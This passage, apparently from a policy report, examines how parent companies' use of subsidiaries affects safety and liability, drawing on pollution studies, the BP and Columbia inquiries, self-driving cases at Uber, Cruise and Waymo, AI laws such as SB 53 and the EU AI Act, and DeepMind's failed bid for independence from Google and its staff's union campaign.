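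Lee and Bansal also looked at where groups placed their polluting sites in 2013. Among groups with headquarters in states with strict environmental policies, a site run directly by the parent had a 14% chance of being a polluting one, and a site four layers down had a 34% chance. In lenient states, the layer made almost no difference. They infer that parents use the layers to protect themselves where they have the most to fear from regulators. The pattern is less consistent in the raw figures, where polluting sites made up the same share of the third layer as of the parents' own sites, and the lowest layers contained only 64 sites.

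The 39% figure is much larger than the effect of the Bestfoods ruling, but it does not show that adding a layer causes pollution. Companies choose where to put each plant, and they may move one further down the corporate structure because they expect it to become dirtier. Lee and Bansal found that groups with higher emissions tended to add layers in the following years, and they say they cannot establish cause and effect. Akey and Appel have stronger evidence of causation because judges, not the companies, decided which parents received more protection.

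A company can also move hazardous work outside the group. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later. A large company has a reason to pass such work to a small one that may no longer exist when the victims sue. As American liability rules changed between 1967 and 1980, small firms entered hazardous industries at an increasing rate. Hansmann and Kraakman describe a similar plan at Shell, which announced after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill that it would use independent contractors to transport crude oil.

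The timing fits the theory, but new workplace and environmental regulations arrived in the same period and may have changed who entered these industries. Hansmann and Kraakman also note that Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of the small firms were subsidiaries. Ringleb and Wiggins's study therefore suggests that liability pushes dangerous work towards companies with few assets, but it does not show whether independent companies handle that work less carefully than subsidiaries do.

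### When headquarters stops checking

Lee and Bansal also consider whether a distant plant might pollute more because headquarters pays less attention to it. BP's American refineries show how serious such inattention can be. In March 2005, an explosion at the company's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged BP to appoint an independent panel, and BP appointed and paid for one led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state.

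The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined how BP oversaw safety at five refineries. According to a summary by the Department of Energy (2007), BP's decentralised management had left refinery managers wide discretion. Izundu reports that BP had no senior leader dedicated to process safety (preventing explosions, fires and leaks) in refining. BP had worked hard on personal safety, and took falling injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe too. But a drop in injuries such as slips on stairs is weak evidence that a tank won't explode.

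The panel was not asked to find the cause of the explosion, and it could not decide whether cost-cutting was to blame. It also studied only one company, with no comparison group. Still, its findings suggest that ownership by a rich parent is not enough to ensure safety, because BP owned the refineries outright, had a lot to lose, and could have intervened at any time.

The Bestfoods ruling can make this problem worse. A parent company can set general policies and approve budgets without losing its protection from liability, but it may lose that protection if its staff take charge of hazardous waste at the subsidiary's plant. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise headquarters to stay out of the decisions that most need checking.

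The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit but did not get them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. The managers responsible for the shuttle programme's schedule and budget could also waive technical requirements, and the safety staff depended on the programme for much of their funding.

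The board told NASA to create an independent technical authority. The authority would set the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who had advised the Columbia board, later sat on the BP panel. The panel proposed a related remedy, an independent monitor that would report to BP's board for five years, according to CBS News.

 

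Both inquiries wanted to separate the people who check for danger from the people who have a deadline to meet, but neither wanted the refineries or the shuttle programme to become separate organisations. A company can make either change without the other. If it moves an AI lab into a subsidiary but lets the lab's executives judge their own test results, the owner has less to lose and nobody new can object. It could instead keep the lab as a division and give the testers their own budget, a veto over releases and direct access to the board. The parent would then still pay for any harm, and the lab's head could not overrule the testers.

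The Columbia board's design also required the checkers to analyse hazards and judge anomalies themselves, which kept them close to the engineering. Moving testers to another department, as Google did with its responsibility team in 2026, changes whom they report to but does not by itself give them power to stop a release. The evidence for independent checkers is expert judgement after disasters, not a comparison like Akey and Appel's. But independent checkers address a weakness that limited liability cannot explain, because managers can overlook a danger even when their company would pay for all the harm.

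### How far this carries to AI labs

A Superfund cleanup costs $43 million on average, which could ruin a small industrial subsidiary but not a leading AI lab. So the pollution studies apply more directly to a small new AI subsidiary, or to a catastrophe that even the largest lab could not pay for.

However, a lab's high valuation can overstate what victims would receive. Suppose a lab owns $100 billion of chips and data centres and has borrowed $60 billion against them. Its lenders would collect first, leaving at most $40 billion for victims and everyone else. xAI had billions of dollars of debt when it became a subsidiary of SpaceX, so its headline value probably overstates what victims could collect.

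The companies in Akey and Appel's study were also subject to Superfund, an unusually strict law that makes polluters pay for cleanups whether or not they were careless. No federal law makes American AI developers liable in the same way, so someone harmed by a model may have to prove that the developer was at fault and that the model caused the harm. If such claims usually fail, a parent saves little by putting its lab in a subsidiary, but it also has little financial reason to be careful when the lab is a division. The safety advantage of keeping a lab in-house therefore grows as liability law becomes stricter.

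The legal boundary may also protect an AI parent less than it protects a manufacturer. Other Alphabet companies employ everyone who works for DeepMind's British subsidiary, and Google supplies the computers. If a court applied the reasoning in Bestfoods to an AI accident, it could find that Google's staff had built and run the system, and hold Google directly liable. A subsidiary with its own staff, data centres and safety managers would protect its parent better.

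The companies in Akey and Appel's study reduced prevention without changing how much they produced, so an observer who counted only their products would have missed the change. An AI lab could likewise shorten its tests or put off security work while releasing models at the usual rate. To detect this, an outsider would need to know how much time and money the lab spends on safety.

These studies are less informative about labs with no parent. Akey and Appel found that stand-alone plants did not change after the ruling, but they did not ask whether such plants were cleaner or dirtier to begin with. A spin-off removes both a parent that might press for less care and that parent's assets. Lee and Bansal suggest in a single sentence that groups developing AI might use subsidiaries to protect their established businesses. That is a reasonable guess, but they had no data on AI companies.

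### Whose revenue the law counts

Lawmakers can make corporate boundaries matter less by treating a group as one company. California partly does this in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that "together with its affiliates" had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same party.

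A parent therefore cannot avoid these duties by putting its lab in a subsidiary with little revenue. Sister companies' revenue counts too, so SpaceX's would probably have counted towards xAI's total before the two merged, since Elon Musk controlled both. A minority investor's revenue does not count unless the investor has control. Excluding it makes no difference to Anthropic or OpenAI, whose own revenues are far above the threshold.

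A spin-off could greatly reduce a lab's obligations under the act. Suppose a lab with $200 million in revenue trains a model above the computing threshold. While a large parent owns it, the lab must publish a safety framework and follow it. Once a spin-off ends the parent's control, the lab falls below the revenue threshold and no longer needs a framework. It must still publish some information about new models and report critical safety incidents, but the act's civil penalties would no longer apply to it, because they cover only large frontier developers.

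SB 53 combines the group's revenue only to decide who has these duties. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, however rich the parent is, and the act does not make a parent compensate people harmed by its subsidiary's model.

In the European Union, the maximum fine also depends on revenue. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act defines a provider as the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Article 101 refers to providers' "annual total worldwide turnover" but does not specify whether a parent's turnover counts.

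By contrast, Article 99 of the act, which covers offences such as using a banned AI practice, bases the maximum fine on the turnover of an "undertaking". In EU competition law, this word can cover a parent and its subsidiaries together. The EU's Court of Justice gave it the same meaning for data protection fines in 2025, in a case about the Danish furniture retailer ILVA. The Commission could argue that Article 101 should work the same way, but a subsidiary could reply that lawmakers used "undertaking" in Article 99 and not in Article 101.

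DeepMind's British subsidiary had revenue of £1,325 million in 2024, while Alphabet's was about $350 billion. A maximum fine of 3% would be about £40 million if it were based on the subsidiary's revenue and $10.5 billion if it were based on Alphabet's. Google would have difficulty presenting the subsidiary as the provider because it sells Gemini under its own name. A parent whose lab released models under the lab's own name would have a better argument. If the parent spun the lab off, the maximum fine would depend only on the new company's revenue.

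## What happened at self-driving subsidiaries

Self-driving cars crash in public and investigators often publish their findings, so outsiders know more about how self-driving units have handled danger than about how most AI labs have. Three of these units differed in how separate they were from their parent companies. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) was a division of the company when one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise was a subsidiary of General Motors (GM) with outside shareholders and considerable freedom. Waymo belongs to Alphabet and also has outside investors.

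### Uber and the death in Tempe

Uber set up its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), in 2015. By 2018 ATG was one of Uber's six divisions and had more than 1,000 staff. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

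The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software alternately classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. ATG had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system detected that a collision was imminent. But ATG had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if that would only make the crash less severe. ATG had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two radar systems might interfere. The remaining safeguard was the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

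The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed ATG's "inadequate safety culture" among the contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight. ATG had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. In the autumn of 2017, ATG cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though ATG had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the year before the crash. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that ATG's cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in the previous 18 months, most of them minor.

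These findings concern ATG's own management, not orders from Uber's headquarters. No one outside the company had to approve ATG's plans, because Arizona did not require an application to test a car with a person inside. ATG halted testing the day after the crash, and the governor suspended its right to test in the state a week later. The NTSB's chairman said the organisation "did not make safety the top priority," according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

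When ATG went back on the road in December 2018, it had a safety department independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars. Each car carried two people again, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and any employee could ask for testing to stop. ATG also simulated the Tempe crash with its newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. This was the company's own test, but the NTSB agreed that some of the changes could have altered the outcome.

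ATG made all these changes while it was still a division. The following spring, Toyota (2019) announced that it, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund would invest $1 billion in a new ATG company. The deal valued ATG at $7.25 billion, so the three investors got about 14% and Uber kept control, much as in an equity carve-out. The motive seems to have been financial, since Fortune (2019) reported that investors were nervous about the unit's losses as Uber prepared to list its shares, and had pressed its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, to spin ATG off or find outside funding.

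Even with the new money, ATG was spending roughly $500 million a year and would have run out by the end of 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber sells its self-driving vehicles arm* (2020). The pandemic had also badly hurt Uber's main business. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, and to invest $400 million in the buyer. Uber gave up control but remained a large shareholder. The South China Morning Post reported that the deal valued ATG at $4 billion and gave Uber 26% of Aurora and two seats on its board. Aurora also promised to launch its cars on Uber's network, so it would still rely on Uber to reach customers.

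### Cruise and its regulators

GM bought Cruise in 2016 and still owned about 79% of it in 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that GM had largely let Cruise run itself while staying in close touch with its leaders. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, also led Cruise's board, according to *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response*. Cruise's independence was therefore informal, and GM could end it at any time.

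On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at about 19 miles per hour and stopped briefly. Its software had lost track of her and treated the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise cars had driven more than five million miles before one injured a pedestrian.

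Cruise's account of the crash damaged the company more than the crash itself did. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told regulators, and filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They found that an engineer had told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the morning after the crash, and that more than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise briefed officials later that day.

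At those briefings, Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed it and then wait for questions. A bad internet connection probably kept the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) from seeing the video properly, so none of them asked. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours but took ten days to send it to the DMV. A paralegal prepared Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA with little supervision from the company's lawyers, and both reports omitted the dragging. Reporters saw only a clip that ended before the Cruise car reached the woman.

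Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive anyone. The second conclusion deserves less weight than the first, because the firm's clients were Cruise and GM and it did not interview the regulators. *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) notes that Cruise paid for the work. The report itself includes some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

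The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, after hearing about the dragging from another agency. Cruise stopped driverless operations in the rest of the country only after that. GM, which had controlled Cruise all along, then replaced nearly all of Cruise's management, changed the board and cut almost a quarter of the staff. Quinn Emanuel attributes the mistakes in the briefings to Cruise's executives, and nothing in its account suggests that GM told them to keep quiet. But GM wanted the business to grow. Its annual report for 2022 gave Cruise's goal as delivering self-driving services "as soon as possible," with safety as the "gating metric," meaning the measure that determined how fast it could go.

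Much less is known about how Cruise reviewed the safety of its cars than about how ATG did. Quinn Emanuel left that subject to engineers, and Exponent, the engineering firm that analysed the crash, did not examine the company's wider safety systems. In 2024 GM gave up on robotaxis and turned to automated driving for private cars, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025). GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. Cruise's outside shareholders could not keep the business going without GM's money.

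### Waymo's record

Alphabet owns both Waymo and Google DeepMind, and both spent years losing money, which Alphabet could afford. The Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo also raised $2.25 billion from car makers and private equity groups in 2020 to expand to new places.

Waymo's researchers regularly compare its crash rate per million driverless miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for road type, vehicle type and unreported crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes the results for the first 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than that estimate. A later study of 56.7 million miles found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

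Waymo's staff helped write all of these studies, but insurance claims offer a partial check because claimants have no reason to favor the company. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars generated 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers did. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was with people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance. Fatal crashes are too rare to assess well over any of these distances.

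In November 2026 regulators found faults that such averages can hide. On the 11th, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety." It acted because three cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and carrying the public.

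Waymo then also stopped freeway driving in its other markets, which the DMV had no power to require. Waymo had now halted freeway rides in California twice that year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). A week later Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs the traffic. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo said the closed-lane fault had caused no collisions or injuries.

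An older fault may be more worrying because Waymo thought it had fixed it. Its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company finished installing new software to correct this in November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after that date. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked. Waymo's cars may well be much safer than human drivers on an ordinary trip and still handle school buses and roadworks badly. An error in Waymo's software may also affect every car in the fleet, whereas a bad human driver affects only one.

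Alphabet's role in these decisions, if any, is not public. It is also not known whether the outside investors pushed for faster expansion or more caution.

### Why three cases settle little

| | ATG, 2018 | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Division of Uber | 79% GM, plus outside shareholders | Alphabet subsidiary with outside investors |
| Permit needed from the state | No | Yes | Yes |
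| First to halt driving | ATG, the next day | California's DMV, after 22 days | California's DMV, on freeways only |
| Known pressure | Losses, and a wish to run more test cars | Expansion, and hostile press coverage | Expansion to new cities |

The records of ATG, Waymo and Cruise do not establish that a separate company with outside investors is safer than a division. Waymo had that structure and a better safety record than ATG, which was a division, but Cruise's ownership was much like Waymo's and its record was far worse. ATG's safety practices also changed more between March and December 2018 than at any other time on record, while its ownership stayed the same.

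The units also differed in several other ways that could affect safety. ATG was testing an unfinished system that relied on a person to catch its mistakes, while Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by February 2026. Alphabet could pay for years of slow development, but Uber was losing money and its investors wanted ATG's costs off its books. ATG and Cruise were both trying to catch up with Waymo, which gave them more reason to hurry. Arizona required almost nothing of ATG, while California could withdraw a permit immediately. With three cases and at least four rival explanations, comparing the units cannot isolate the effect of ownership.

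Luck also affects accident records. Suppose two units are equally safe, and each averages one serious accident per 10 million miles. Over five million miles, each has a 39% chance of at least one serious accident. There is a 48% chance that only one of them has an accident, so nearly half the time an observer would see a difference in safety that doesn't exist.

The parent's reasons for separating a unit also make the comparison less clear, as in the studies of spin-offs. Uber sold part of ATG because the unit's losses alarmed investors. Cruise's conduct may also have more to do with its industry than its owner. Luu, an engineer who wrote a commentary on the Quinn Emanuel report, thinks the behaviour the report condemns is normal at technology companies, and probably more open than at most large ones.

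The cases are better evidence about how safety fails inside a unit than about who should own it. At ATG, the same person was responsible for running the tests and judging their risks, a conflict that the *Columbia* board also found at NASA. Uber removed this conflict by creating an independent safety department, without selling any shares in ATG. At Cruise, the executives who wanted to defend the company also decided what the public would see. GM had enough votes to replace them at any time before the crash, but did so only after a regulator had acted.

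That regulator had power over Cruise because the company needed its permission to operate. Voluntary arrangements covered far fewer companies. The NTSB found that by late 2019, 62 developers held testing permits in California, but only 16 had sent the federal government a voluntary report on their safety practices. American AI labs don't need a permit to release a model, although the standards body that Hassabis proposed might eventually impose a similar requirement.

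## DeepMind's attempts to gain independence from Google

DeepMind's co-founders, Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, spent about six years trying to persuade Google to accept limits on its control of the lab. At Uber and GM, by contrast, the parent company decided how separate its self-driving unit would be.

Most of what outsiders know about these talks comes from three accounts. Hodson's 2019 article draws on 25 sources, most of them anonymous, and Hassabis refused repeated interview requests. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had ended, also citing unnamed people. Mallaby's biography is the fullest account. Hassabis cooperated with it, so it probably explains the founders' reasons better than it explains Google's.

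### The conditions of the sale

Hassabis did not have to sell DeepMind. Hodson reports that the company had plenty of cash in 2013 and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund its research by designing games. But Google could offer far more money and computing power, and Hassabis wanted both without giving up control. DeepMind was to operate as a separate entity, and he insisted that it stay in London. He also made the sale conditional on nobody using its technology for military purposes.

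The most ambitious term was the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology. Senior barristers in London drafted the agreement, and both companies signed it in the year before the purchase. A person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that it gave DeepMind solid legal grounds for keeping the technology from Google. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board, but neither company published the members' names. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement and said that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

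Even if the source was right about the agreement's legal force, the agreement covered only AGI, which did not exist. Google could use DeepMind's other inventions, such as its software for cooling data centres, without asking the board. Somebody would also have had to decide when a system had become AGI, and Google would have had a strong financial reason to say that it had not. The founders spent the next six years looking for something better, which suggests that they saw the agreement's weakness.

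DeepMind's safety board met only once, in August 2015, at SpaceX. Musk and Hoffman attended, and later helped to set up OpenAI. People who understand AI well enough to judge a lab's plans may also be able to fund or found a competitor, and nothing stopped these two from doing so. After that, Hassabis had good reason to be wary of showing his plans to another panel of outsiders. The membership of the Ethics Board that Hodson describes was secret, so it is hard to tell whether it was the same body as the safety board.

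### Nine directors

In the same month as the SpaceX meeting, Google announced that it would become part of a new holding company, Alphabet, and that some of its more speculative businesses would become separate companies alongside it. This gave DeepMind's founders a natural opportunity to ask for a company with its own board.

Under one proposal that Mallaby describes, the board would have had nine members: three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Five votes make a majority, so either side would have needed two of the independents to win a disputed vote. The balance of power therefore depended heavily on who chose the independents. If Alphabet chose them, it could have expected to start with six votes.

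Share ownership mattered just as much. If Alphabet had kept all the shares, it could have dismissed the independent directors as soon as they sided with DeepMind, unless the company's constitution let someone else block it.

In 2016 the negotiations reached a term sheet, a usually non-binding summary of a deal's main points, but it did not lead to independence. Google had more to lose by then. That March, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in Seoul, in a match that Hodson says 280 million people watched. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive the year before, was telling shareholders that computing was moving to an "AI first" world. Google had bought DeepMind two years earlier as a long-term research bet, but it was now planning its products around the technology in which DeepMind excelled.

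### Five billion dollars from outsiders

The founders also made plans to leave. According to Mallaby, they hoped to raise $5 billion from outside investors, including the $1 billion that Hoffman had pledged. DeepMind lost £470 million (about $630 million) in 2018, so $5 billion would have covered such losses for about eight years, or about six and a half if Google had stopped buying the lab's services. An independent DeepMind would also have had to buy computing power from Google or one of its competitors, which might have shortened that time further.

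But the main obstacle was Google's ownership, not money. Google held DeepMind's shares, and through them its code and patents. The founders could resign, and many researchers might have followed them, but they could not take the company with them without Google's consent. They also had a personal reason to wait. A source told Hodson in 2019 that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with all their earnings from the sale. Hodson doubted that this would sway Hassabis, who seemed to care about money mainly as a way to pay for his work.

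The outside money was therefore more useful as a threat than as a plan. Google did not want its best researchers to start a rival lab with $5 billion in backing. But such a threat loses force if nobody carries it out, and the founders kept negotiating.

### A company without shareholders

A more radical proposal was to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company". British law doesn't recognise that name, and the underlying legal form was a company limited by guarantee, which charities and clubs in Britain often use. Such a company has members instead of shareholders. The members can appoint and remove directors, and each promises to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company fails. According to the Journal, the founders reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

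This structure would have fixed the nine-member board's weakness, because Alphabet would have had no shares it could use to dismiss anyone. Control would then have depended on who the members were, and Alphabet could have kept it by appointing most of them.

It would also have required Alphabet to give up much more. Amazon and Google have given up votes at Anthropic but kept their shares, so they still profit if the company succeeds. A company limited by guarantee has no shares, so Alphabet would have had to rely on a contract, such as a licence to use DeepMind's technology, for any return on the £400 million it had paid and the losses it had covered since.

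In 2017 DeepMind's leaders told their staff about the plan to become a global interest company, though only Google could grant this and it was still negotiating. Google then redrafted the terms. The announcement probably made failure more damaging for Hassabis, who now had to explain every delay to researchers expecting to work for an independent lab.

By 2018 the terms included $15 billion from Google over ten years. This was generous, but the lab would still have depended on Google for most of its money. Even a funder with no vote can delay a payment, dispute whether the lab has met its conditions, or decline to renew the deal.

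The sum would also have looked small before the ten years were over. Alphabet expected to spend about $180 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, so $1.5 billion would have covered about three days of that spending. To compete with the leading labs, an independent DeepMind would have had to ask Google or other investors for more money, and they could have demanded new rights in return.

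### How the talks ended

Pichai, who already ran Google, also took charge of Alphabet when Larry Page stepped down in December 2019. In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks. The Journal first reported this in May, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, and described it as an example of large technology companies tightening their control over AI research.

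People familiar with the plans told the Journal that the proposed structure made no financial sense for Alphabet, because it had invested so much in the lab and was willing to keep funding it. This is believable, since DeepMind's founders could offer little in exchange for independence except their continued work, which Alphabet was already getting.

*DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* reports that staff also learned that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee their research instead. The earlier proposal would have given Alphabet a third of the seats on a nine-director board. DeepMind said publicly that it had explored different structures with Alphabet over the years and still had operational autonomy and its parent's full support.

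### Merging the lab into Google

That autonomy shrank over the next five years. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of both. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an attempt to keep from falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis gained many more researchers, but he now led the group that built Google's main AI models, which made a separation much harder to imagine.

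The merger also made the promises of 2014 harder to apply. People from both labs built Gemini, so it is not obvious whether it counts as DeepMind's technology. A ban on military use of DeepMind's work, or a board's authority over DeepMind's AGI, is difficult to enforce once the lab's work is mixed with its parent's. When Google let the Pentagon use Gemini in 2026, a lawyer relying on the 2014 conditions would first have had to show that they covered the model.

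A year after the merger, Pichai moved Google Research's remaining large-model teams and its responsible-AI staff into DeepMind. In a note to employees, which Google published, he said that bringing the model teams together would concentrate the most computing-intensive work and give product teams a single place to go for models. He also said that the changes would make it clearer who was accountable at each stage, and that Google was standardising what an AI feature must pass before launch. He ended the note by warning employees that Google was a business, not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics."

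When Hassabis became DeepMind's chairman in August 2026, nobody replaced him as chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the senior vice-president who now runs the lab, oversees research on new models as well as the Gemini app and the teams that serve developers, according to the messages Pichai and Hassabis sent to staff. He is therefore responsible for both the research and products that depend on it.

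Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lack of a new chief executive meant the rest of Google was partly absorbing the lab. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend." Another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. The engineers also saw power shifting to California, where Kavukcuoglu works. Some staff wondered whether Google would eventually ease Hassabis out.

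Google disputes much of this. Its spokesperson promised that the lab would keep its autonomy and told Nolan that Hassabis and many of DeepMind's other leaders would stay in London. Hassabis presented the change as his own decision. He told staff that he wanted time for "the big picture" when AGI felt close, and that Kavukcuoglu had been managing the Gemini models well for a while. Jeff Dean's departure on the same day made the change look more like an upheaval, but a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) said that the two moves were unrelated.

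Both accounts may be true. A senior vice-president can have as much freedom as a chief executive if Pichai allows it, and Google could always have taken the chief executive title away from Hassabis. But titles affect expectations. A lab with its own chief executive still looks like a company that might one day leave, rather than just another part of Google under a senior vice-president.

The transfer of about 90 responsibility staff to Google's global affairs division in September had a more direct effect on safety work. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, it was part of a wider effort to fold DeepMind into Google. The team's work included studying how people interact with chatbots and the psychological effects. DIGITIMES reports that some inside the company worried about the team's ability to spot cybersecurity threats in new models. Google denies that the move will weaken its safety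 work. Either way, Kavukcuoglu no longer manages these people, and DeepMind has lost direct control of a group it would have needed as an independent lab.

### The staff try a union

By 2026 some of DeepMind's employees were using labour law to pursue an aim its founders had failed to achieve through company law. Their campaign began after Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and it became public as a result of the Pentagon contract of April 2026. In May, two British unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representing DeepMind's London staff. Nolan describes this as the first formal attempt to unionise a leading AI lab.

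The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* reports that 98% had voted for a union. Google told Fortune (2026) that no vote to unionise had taken place at that stage. The 98% probably refers to staff who had already joined the campaign, so it is a poor guide to opinion among the roughly 1,000 people the unions wanted to represent.

The employees want Google to stop supplying AI to armed forces and to restore its pledge on weapons. They also want an independent ethics body, much as DeepMind's founders did in 2014. The founders could make one a condition of selling their company, whereas the employees have to rely on being hard to replace.

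On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. A spokesperson quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday." According to WIRED, an employee at the first meeting read out a letter complaining that Google had treated staff as "a problem handed off to HR," and HR representatives interrupted twice. The letter also accused Google of closing or changing internal chat forums and preventing staff from replying to company-wide messages about the union. DeepMind told WIRED that the appropriate representatives had attended. The two sides also disagreed about which employees the union should cover.

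On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises another WIRED report, quotes John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union as saying that managers had treated staff concerns as "an administrative box-ticking exercise." Google DeepMind said it had listened to employees for and against a union and had acted in good faith throughout. The organisers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will follow their example.

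*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), from a publication sympathetic to the union, is the most recent account. By the start of December, organisers expected a vote soon among about 1,200 staff and hoped more than half would take part. They want a contract that lets employees refuse, on ethical grounds, to work on projects such as technology for automated killing or mass surveillance. DeepMind's lawyers argue that a union may negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts the company accepts.

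British law gives the company a strong argument for refusing to discuss the Pentagon contract with a union. When the committee orders an employer to recognise a union, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless it agrees to cover other subjects. The staff could therefore win the ballot and still have no legal right to discuss the contract. They would have to press Google in other ways, most obviously by threatening to leave or strike. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has not laid anyone off for years and worries about losing researchers, so the company might take such a threat seriously. But Hassabis could make much the same threat in 2016, and Google did not give in to him.

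The campaign may already have led the company to reconsider its limits on what staff can say. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November that London employees resented the legal limits on discussing their work. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had resigned over military contracts, published an employment agreement that barred staff from criticising DeepMind for the rest of their lives. She looked for similar terms at other leading labs and found none as strict. According to Steinhorn, the company is now looking at changing the clause, including for people who have already signed it.

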